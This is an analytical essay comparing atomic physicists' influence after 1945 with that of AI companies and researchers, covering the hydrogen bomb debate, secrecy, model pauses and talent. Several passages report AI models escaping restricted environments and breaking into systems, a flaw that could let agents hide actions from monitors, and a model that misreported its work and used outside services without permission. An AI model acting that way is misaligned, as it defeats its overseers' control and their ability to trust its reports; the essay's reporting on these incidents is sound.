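Bradbury, a Stanford physicist and naval reserve officer, had agreed to run Los Alamos for six months and stayed for 25 years. He kept the laboratory together by giving it definite work, beginning with the bombs for two tests against ships at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Groves supported him and paid for better housing, and some of the physicists who had left came back in the summers as consultants. In 1948 Los Alamos tested new designs that used fissile material much more efficiently. By the middle of that year, the country had about 50 bombs,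 up from nine two years earlier, and had made them without most of the senior scientists who designed the first ones.

Even so, the bomb of 1945 needed upkeep. The plutonium bomb had a neutron source at its centre containing polonium, half of which decays every 138 days, so somebody had to keep making replacements. A trained team needed days to assemble each weapon. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, its chairman, David Lilienthal, was shocked at how few bombs were ready. But technicians and less famous physicists could do the upkeep and assembly, and the Nagasaki design stayed in the stockpile until about 1950. The state still needed a laboratory, but almost no individual scientist was essential.

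### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the government seemed to need its physicists again. Teller, Lawrence and several officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The bomb would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but nobody yet had a design that worked. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee what to do. Eight of the committee's nine members, including Conant, Fermi and Rabi, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer as chair. Their access to government was more secure than that of the four physicists of 1945, because Congress had created their committee.

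The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the Super, but it did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. It asked the Commission to study how to make more fissile material and to intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" of building the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. Only full-scale tests, possibly many, could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, its makers could enlarge the explosion almost without limit by adding deuterium, which was cheap.

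Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, advised the United States never to build the weapon. They argued that a bomb that devastated such a vast area would mainly kill civilians, and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. They said the possibility of a Soviet Super did not justify an American one, because an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union and the United States could respond with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped American restraint would set an example.

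Fermi and Rabi used stronger language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their recommendation was more conditional. The majority wanted a commitment that did not depend on the Soviet answer, while Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to renounce the programme on ethical grounds and invite other countries to join a pledge against such weapons. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

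The advice had a good chance of being accepted. Lilienthal agreed with it, and the five commissioners divided three to two against a crash programme. But in a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that they could not finally settle the question themselves. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence. When they met him on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided within minutes to go ahead. That day he announced that the Commission would continue work on every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who became the first director of the Livermore laboratory, recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Truman had overruled a unanimous committee.

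Truman's question shows why the committee's technical standing did not help it much. Its members had correctly told him that the weapon was probably feasible, and if Americans could make it, so could Russians. Soviet physicists were already working on one, and they tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted a pledge, because Truman never offered him one. The government later made more fissile material and battlefield weapons, as the committee had suggested, but the armed forces wanted both anyway.

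### The physicists who said yes

Truman could also listen to other physicists. FAS, drawing on Gilpin, describes the dispute of 1949 and 1950 as the first major split among the atomic scientists. The members of the General Advisory Committee thought restraint would prove American sincerity about ending the arms race. Teller and Lawrence thought nuclear control could work only in a completely open world, and that the race was unavoidable until the two sides settled their political differences.

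Teller had foreseen that a refusal would achieve little. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that scientists could only delay it by some years. In 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that Teller's favourite design would not work. Fermi helped with the calculations, although he had called the weapon evil a few months before. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a design that did work. Richard Garwin, a 23-year-old who had taken no part in the Manhattan Project, turned it into a device that could be tested, and Los Alamos exploded it in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. It was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and came two years before the end of the committee's five-year estimate.

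Refusals made it hard for Teller to recruit theorists, and in March 1950 he published an appeal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for physicists to return to the laboratories. If many more had stayed away, the programme might have taken longer. But Bethe, who at first declined to join and publicly opposed the bomb, went back to help after the Korean War began and a workable design appeared. It was hard to keep refusing once the weapon looked inevitable, and the government never had to offer the objectors a say over the bomb's use to get their help.

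### What an AI company delivers

A company that sells a frontier model usually delivers much less than the Manhattan Project did, because the weights stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company runs. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, its most capable line of models, through its own service and Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. If the supplier ends the service, the customer keeps only the work already done, as Anthropic's customers found when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

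Military customers can sometimes get closer to owning the product. The Pentagon had Claude installed on networks that Anthropic could not reach, which was much more like taking delivery of a bomb. But an installed model doesn't improve by itself, while the software around it changes, researchers find new ways to trick it, and competitors release better models. A government could keep using an old model for years for a task like sorting documents, where it might be good enough, but it probably would not be good enough for finding weaknesses in the software of an enemy who may have a newer model.

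### How long a model stays ahead

The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how long leading AI models stay ahead. It combines scores on more than 50 tests into a single index, and counts a model as the leader from its release until a higher-scoring model comes out. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

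A buyer that wants the best model therefore has to keep buying new ones. By Epoch AI's scores, a ministry that bought the leading model at New Year 2026 and upgraded each time a better one came out would have fallen behind in February, March and April. The physicists had nothing like this leverage over the government after 1945. But the ministry could switch companies each time, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude, so most of the leverage belongs to the industry rather than to any one company.

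The leading company changes less often than every seven weeks, because several leading models overtook one from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, for example, and its GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. OpenAI led on Epoch AI's scores from June to November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days before OpenAI regained the lead. A company can stay at or near the top for a long time by replacing its own products quickly.

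The index also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and some of the gaps are within the margin of error, so a customer might not notice them. The seven-week figure therefore seems to overstate how quickly models become obsolete. But the small gaps also mean that the leading models are close substitutes, which reduces a company's leverage over a state. Even the best open-weight models, which no supplier can switch off, have been only about four months behind in 2026. Mythos, which for a time had no close substitute, was an exception.

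### Holding back the next version

An AI company keeps replacing its product, so it can withhold the next version. The General Advisory Committee had no such power over the hydrogen bomb. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused work on their own models or held one back without needing anyone's permission.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | It released GPT-6 Astra in September |
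| August | Anthropic | Its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, for several weeks | Its rivals kept releasing models |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | It resumed with internet access blocked |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next flagship model, until at least January | It moved staff to safety work |

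Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks in an environment, which is a simulated workplace or computer system.

OpenAI's August pause came after models it was testing escaped their restricted environment in July. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The pause covered only one stage of training for models that OpenAI intended to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety. Anthropic described its own August pause in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which also announced a halt to external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

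In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before ending the pause.

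The repairs may not have been enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a review, done earlier in the year, that found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

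OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a separate reason. The model was better than earlier ones at long tasks without human help, but it failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it continued tasks and used outside services without permission. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.

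Researchers had more influence here than most of the physicists did. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*, and the executives acted on them within weeks of the planned launch. The 1949 committee warned a government that wanted the weapon more because a rival might get it. OpenAI also has rivals, but a model that misleads its users is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so the researchers were asking for something the company had commercial reasons to want. Their success is weaker evidence of how much influence researchers would have if a model were safe to sell but dangerous in some other way.

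Anthropic's delay in November came closest to the choice that the General Advisory Committee had recommended, although Dario Amodei, unlike the committee's majority, was proposing to build the next models later. He announced the delay in an essay on 30 November and said that no incident had caused it. The company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained its next generation of models, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other staff to follow, but that smaller research projects continued.

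### Whether governments or rivals responded

None of this was leverage in the strict sense, because neither company told a government it would withhold a model until it got something in return. Amodei's essay combined a delay with a request for a federal law that would make companies assess risks before each new round of training, open their models to government or licensed testers, and let a regulator block a dangerous release. But Anthropic was going to delay whether or not Congress acted, so Congress lost nothing by ignoring the request.

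OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, too late to have produced the White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed the next day. The accord also did not oblige anyone to pause. The accidents behind the pauses may have influenced officials more than the pauses themselves did. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and in October Clayton was considering a duty to report incidents, which would address that kind of activity.

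Rivals have not clearly followed either. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, but each was dealing with its own security incidents. Within hours of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI might surpass human intelligence, which is different from delaying a model. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Pausing for a few weeks had evidently not driven away investors or stopped it from competing.

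Some people doubt that the leading companies' calls for a slowdown are a sacrifice. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown would entrench those companies just as smaller firms were trying to catch up. The effect depends on who has to slow down. If OpenAI alone holds back a model, its competitors gain, but a rule that froze everyone in place would protect whoever was ahead. A government has good reason to be suspicious when the leaders propose such a rule, even if the safety argument for it is sound.

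A long delay might affect Chinese developers more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind the Americans and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models partly by training on the models' outputs. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might fall about six months further behind. On this view, holding back a release would reduce the American lead less than most people assume, while limiting training would reduce it more.

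That is a forecast about a slowdown across the whole American industry, and the delays of 2026 were too short and too scattered to test it. Still, it suggests that a company could put foreign competitors at a real disadvantage by keeping its best model to itself. The American government might welcome that, as long as it could still use the model.

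## Classified knowledge and published methods

A company that keeps its best model private relies on secrecy, as the atomic physicists did even before the Army hired them. Secrecy gave the physicists influence, because so few people knew about the bomb that an official who wanted advice on it had to ask one of them. But it also limited their influence, because the government decided who could know about the bomb, what they could say and which meetings they could attend.

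### Szilard's campaign against publication

Physicists started the secrecy themselves. Fermi later said so and held Szilard mostly responsible, in remarks quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). In February 1939, soon after news of nuclear fission reached America, Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, asking him not to publish if he found that splitting uranium released spare neutrons, because these could sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway in March and April. Szilard and Fermi then published their own results, and within weeks German physicists had told their government that a weapon might be possible. Szilard's plan failed because it needed everyone able to do the experiment to agree, and one team refused.

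Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940, when measurements at Columbia University showed that graphite absorbs few neutrons and so was a good material for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi disliked keeping this quiet but gave way. According to a history of classification that Mark and Scher cite, German physicists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The American figures might therefore have helped them a great deal, though probably not enough to give Germany a bomb by 1945, because it spent far less on its programme than the United States did.

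In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. According to Hatz, the researcher Katja Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably contributed to later censorship.

In 1940 a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit began to review fission papers before journals printed them. Authors cooperated voluntarily and could stop, which gave the physicists influence. This is why Szilard's threat to publish was taken seriously that year.

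### Compartmentalisation

Groves's rule was that each person should know only what his job required. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were making material for a bomb, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. Oppenheimer won a partial exception at Los Alamos, where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem at a weekly colloquium.

This rule made a few senior physicists hard to replace as advisers. The Interim Committee could not easily get a second opinion in 1945, because most scientists outside the project did not know it existed. But the rule also made the advice worse. Oppenheimer later testified that he and the other physicists on the committee's panel had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan, yet they had to judge whether a demonstration could end the war. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can severely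 damage an organisation's deliberation, and the panel's work seems a fair example.

Secrecy also kept the scientists' objections from the public. After Hiroshima, Szilard asked to publish his petition to Truman. The Army classified it, and it stayed secret for more than a decade.

### The Smyth Report and Restricted Data

In April 1944 the Army commissioned Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an official history of the project for the public. It released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth could include information that readers needed to understand the project, that scientists already knew or could work out, or that had no bearing on making bombs. As a result, the report contained a lot of physics and very little about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had taken up most of the effort.

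The Smyth Report increased physicists' authority because it led readers to see the bomb mainly as an achievement of physics. It also marked the limit of what physicists could say, and Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties.

Many scientists thought that the wartime secrecy rules should end with the war. In September 1945, Samuel Allison of the University of Chicago threatened that scientists would withhold their labour, telling reporters that they might leave nuclear research to study the colour of butterfly wings unless the government lifted the rules. Scientists supported the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act because it promised civilian control, and it originally treated research liberally. Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told members of Congress that a British physicist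 had passed information to Soviet agents. Congress toughened the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information".

The new section created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission declassified it. Other information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists. A professor who works out something about bomb design on her own has therefore produced Restricted Data, even if she has never worked for the government. In 1954 Congress made it easier to share such data with industry, because it wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, but it kept the basic rule.

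Classification soon limited public argument about the hydrogen bomb. When Bethe wrote an article on the bomb for *Scientific American* in 1950, the Commission objected to parts of it, and the magazine changed the text and burned 3,000 printed copies. The General Advisory Committee's report against the weapon stayed secret until 1974, so when accounts published in the 1950s wrongly claimed that Oppenheimer had obstructed the bomb for political reasons, he could not publish the report to help correct them.

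### Oppenheimer's clearance hearing

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the Commission, and his clearance let officials elsewhere in the government consult him too. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman and a strong supporter of the hydrogen bomb, gave Oppenheimer the chance to resign, but Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

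The Atomic Energy Commission's letter to Oppenheimer made 24 charges. Nearly all concerned his Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before 1943, and the false story he had told security officers about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviet Union. Officials had known most of this when they renewed his clearance in 1947. The final charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and had kept discouraging work on it after Truman decided to develop it.

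A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Its members could read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not. His chief lawyer had no clearance, so he had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more.

The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but it voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June, the day before his contract was due to expire, the Commission upheld that result by four votes to one. The majority dropped the hydrogen bomb as a reason and relied on his associations and what it called defects of character. Smyth, who had written the 1945 report, dissented.

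That timing shows that the government wanted to keep every agency from consulting Oppenheimer. Rabi had told the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Officials could have let the contract lapse, but then another agency might have hired him. Without a clearance he could not lawfully learn the current facts about nuclear weapons, so he could not usefully advise anyone on them, and he never advised the government on them again. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after he died, because the procedure had been unfair.

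After the hearing, the government continued to listen to other scientists it had chosen as advisers. Oppenheimer's own standing had already fallen under Eisenhower. Rabi, who had condemned the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and defended Oppenheimer in 1954, chaired the General Advisory Committee until 1956 and helped persuade Eisenhower to appoint a White House science committee in 1957. Still, Oppenheimer's treatment gave other advisers a reason to be careful, and no one can know how many objections scientists kept to themselves.

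### What AI companies publish

Only some of what a builder needs is published, so the common claim that AI differs from the Manhattan Project because its methods are published is partly true.

| What a builder needs | What outsiders know | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| General methods | A great deal, from papers and university courses | Nobody, once they are in print |
| Training details, such as data and failed experiments | Little about the leading models | The company |
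| Model weights | Everything for open-weight models, nothing for closed ones | The company, unless somebody steals them |
| Computing resources | What the chips are and roughly what they cost | Chipmakers, cloud companies and governments |

The general methods include the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and no government could now make it secret. Companies differ in their training details, and the best evidence on how much they reveal is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

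*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies revealed least about the data and computing power they used in training, how customers used their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI, got no points for basic information such as a model's size and architecture.

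The 17-point fall overstates the change, because the index became stricter in 2025 and replaced many of its indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, so the researchers had to gather information themselves on six companies, including Anthropic. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

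A company can release a model's weights without explaining how it made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released weights, yet they averaged only 30. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose almost everything if it wants to. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and doesn't make the most advanced models, so it probably has less to lose by being open.

AI companies therefore decide who may know how the most capable models work, a power that belonged to the government in 1945. Officials who want to know have to ask the companies or pass a law requiring disclosure. This helps executives get officials to listen, since they can offer information that outside experts lack. It helps researchers only as long as their employer wants them to meet with officials.

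### Bargaining with a four-month lead

Secrecy gives a company leverage over a state only if the state cannot soon get something as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the most capable models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap had grown slightly, if at all.

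Suppose a government loses half a point a month for each month it lags behind the frontier (an invented number, like those in the Nash example). When companies deny it a new model, it falls back on an open-weight model four months behind and loses 2 points a month. If open-weight developers close the gap steadily over four months, the monthly loss shrinks to zero and the total is 4 points. If the companies deny it every later model as well, the government stays four months behind and keeps losing 2 points a month.

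| Lag | Total loss if companies withhold one model | Yearly loss if they withhold every new model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 24 |
| 6.5 months | 10.6 | 39 |
| 8 months | 16 | 48 |

Withholding one model is a weak threat, because a government that can wait a few months for open-weight models to catch up has little reason to give in. Withholding every new model is a stronger threat, but it works only if all the leading companies take part. Otherwise the government can switch to a rival's closed model instead of waiting for an open-weight one.

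Doubling the lag also quadruples the loss when the government loses one model, since it starts twice as far behind and takes twice as long to catch up. The uncertainty about the four-month figure therefore matters. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers could not have prepared for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, the last row of the table may be more accurate. The post's evidence is limited, though, and its private results may exaggerate the gap where testers ran open models through outside providers that degraded them.

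The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Officials wanted Mythos for those capabilities, so a company has somewhat more leverage there. But a model that trails may still be good enough. In an experiment described on the same page, GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for cyber work, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

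The lag could be longer for the American government than for other customers, partly because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies have lost the lead in open models, and that free Chinese alternatives reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. Even large American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. The Pentagon would be much more reluctant to use Chinese models, and if it ruled them out, it would have to use weaker American open models.

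The second is the effect ChinaTalk described, in which followers fall further behind because they cannot train on a hidden model's outputs. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers now commonly use other models' outputs as synthetic training data, a practice called distillation. But a company that refuses only the government and still sells to thousands of businesses gives followers as much to learn from as before. It also keeps its income from those businesses, so the least costly refusal also does the least to lengthen the company's lead.

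### Speaking without a clearance

An AI researcher without a clearance can publish an opinion on government policy without asking an official, which Bethe could not do freely in 1950. Outsiders can also test some of what she says. Academics can download an open-weight model and repeat an experiment on it, while almost nobody outside the hydrogen bomb project could have checked its calculations. This may make AI researchers' public warnings more credible. But officials who dislike one researcher's advice can find another qualified person more easily than the Interim Committee could.

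Outsiders have limited ability to check AI companies' test results. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish results for their main models but often omit details needed to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

Companies also impose secrecy through contracts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and dropped them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality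 agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

Kokotajlo lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models, but in 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. A company can dismiss a researcher without a hearing and far more quickly than the Commission removed Oppenheimer, but it cannot stop her from working elsewhere in the field or discussing public information. Her inside knowledge goes out of date, however, and after a year or two she may know little more about the newest models than other experts do.

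People who work on classified projects have less of this freedom. Once a company installs its models on secret military networks, some of its employees need security clearances and must keep what they learn secret, even after they leave. The employees who know most about military use of AI are therefore the easiest for the state to silence.

### Could the government classify AI research?

The state could remove much of this freedom by creating a version of Restricted Data for AI. The closest court test of that idea is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb largely from public sources and written an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. The Department of Energy argued that the article contained Restricted Data even though no official had given him any, and asked a court to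 stop publication.

In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren ordered The Progressive not to publish Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that courts almost never allow such an order, but thought that the spread of hydrogen bombs could endanger life, and with it every other right. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because clearance required a promise of secrecy, so they could not attend the closed hearing on their own article. Their lawyers could attend but could not tell them what they had heard. In September, a newspaper published similar information. The government dropped the case, the magazine printed the article, and no higher court ruled on whether information can be "born secret", or classified from the moment it is created.

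Mark and Scher think classifying dangerous AI research would be good policy, but they expect it to face serious legal obstacles. An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint. Under a test drawn from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government has to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Publishing a hydrogen bomb design might meet that test, but publishing a training method that could one day contribute to an uncontrollable system probably would not. Congress would also have to pass a law first, since no agency has the authority.

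Model weights would probably get less protection as speech than published training methods. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program, and judges treated source code written for other people to read as speech. They did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Training algorithms are like source code and weights are more like object code, so the government could restrict the release of a model more easily than a paper about how to train one. The restriction would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it used a licensing system with clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal.

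Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destructive power comparable to the bomb's. The break-in at Hugging Face and the abilities of Mythos have since made the danger easier to show a judge. But both are evidence about particular systems, and the government would still have to prove that publishing a particular piece of research would cause the damage. The government would also have to act fast. Mark and Scher estimate that one routine approval for collecting information from companies can take more than 200 days, well over the four-month lag.

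Classification would not bind researchers in China, who publish a great deal. It would most surely affect researchers at home, who would need clearances to follow their own field and could lose them if they annoyed an official. Executives of the few companies with cleared staff might gain access, as the senior physicists did in 1945, but the government would again decide who had it.

### How long a technical secret lasts

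Another reason some people want stricter secrecy is to keep AI from foreign governments. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* criticizes AI companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should be protecting their work like a national defence project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that keeping model weights from foreign adversaries would require security that nobody has ever achieved.

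Los Alamos had fences, censored mail and armed guards, but it still failed to keep its main secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British mission, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested four years later, was a close copy. According to Hatz's summary, Ord draws on this history and expects key ideas in AI to leak at about the same rate even under equally strict security, leaving rivals close behind. He therefore rejects delaying safety research until powerful AI is nearly ready, since the leading team would have very little time to do it.

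The same reasoning applies to a company that hopes to bargain with what it knows. Theft may weaken its position more than it weakened the Manhattan Project's. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design in 1945 but still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas a government that stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run them.

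## Scarce physicists and a larger pool of AI researchers

A thief with enough computers could run a stolen model, but making the next one takes researchers who know how. If few people can do that work, their employer has to pay to keep them and may also have to listen to them. Manhattan Project physicists were in that position for about three years. Whether AI researchers are in the same position now depends on how many people can do the work and whether AI can soon do it instead.

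### How many people can lead the work

Comparing a few famous physicists with hundreds of thousands of people who have AI skills doesn't show that AI researchers are far more replaceable, because it compares the leaders of one group with the whole of the other. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or operated plants. Los Alamos had about eight technical divisions and several dozen smaller groups, so perhaps a few dozen people could have led a large part of the bomb's design. Not all of them were physicists; George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, was a chemist.

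The best-known counts of AI talent date from 2017 to 2019. Belfield cites two, which counted different groups. The research institute of the Chinese company Tencent estimated 300,000 people in 2017, including students and people who applied AI in ordinary businesses. Element AI, a Canadian company, estimated 22,400 to 36,500 in 2019. Its lower figure covered people who had published at leading conferences in a single year, and its higher one came from searching LinkedIn profiles for specialists.

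Counts based on conference papers miss engineers who never publish, and there are more such engineers now that companies keep their techniques secret. Counts based on online profiles include people who exaggerate. Neither method can identify who could improve a frontier model, because the evidence is inside the companies.

All of these figures are now out of date. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received about 4,900 papers in 2018 and more than 21,000 in 2025. A doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so most students who started when Belfield was writing have had time to finish.

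Lists of contributors to particular models give a better idea of the present number. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on its V3 model in December 2024, including business staff and people who labelled data. Google credited more than 3,000 on Gemini 2.5 the following year. Companies have different rules for crediting people, and many contributors could not lead a project. But as a rough estimate, if each of the six or eight companies near the frontier has a few hundred people with substantial experience of training large models, the total is a few thousand, and probably hundreds of them could direct such work.

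*Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary for Brookings published around the start of Trump's second term, gives a much smaller number. The writer recalls an accomplished AI technologist saying that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a leading model. The figure is anecdotal, with no list of names or method to support it, and the writer adds that the number has since grown.

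| Group | Manhattan Project | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with some part in the work or some of the skills | About 125,000 at the peak | 300,000 in 2017, and many more now |
| Trained specialists | A few thousand scientists and engineers | 22,400 to 36,500 in 2019 |
| People with frontier experience | The senior staff of a few laboratories | Perhaps a few thousand |
| People able to lead | A few dozen | "Maybe 100" by the anecdote, probably hundreds now |

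The pool of AI researchers is therefore larger at every level, but the difference at the top is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. The leading AI researchers are also spread across competing companies, whereas the physicists had one buyer for their work.

The companies themselves create some of this scarcity. Brookings explains that staff at frontier laboratories manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that few people can practise on such machines anywhere else. A researcher who resigns in protest therefore usually has to join another frontier company to stay scarce.

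### What companies pay to keep researchers

Pay for the best AI researchers has risen sharply, which suggests that demand has grown faster than supply. In 2018 AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, according to a newspaper report that Belfield cites. By early 2025 the most sought-after researchers were getting $5 million or more. That summer, Meta reportedly agreed to pay a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Oppenheimer earned about $10,000 a year at Los Alamos, or roughly $190,000 in today's money.

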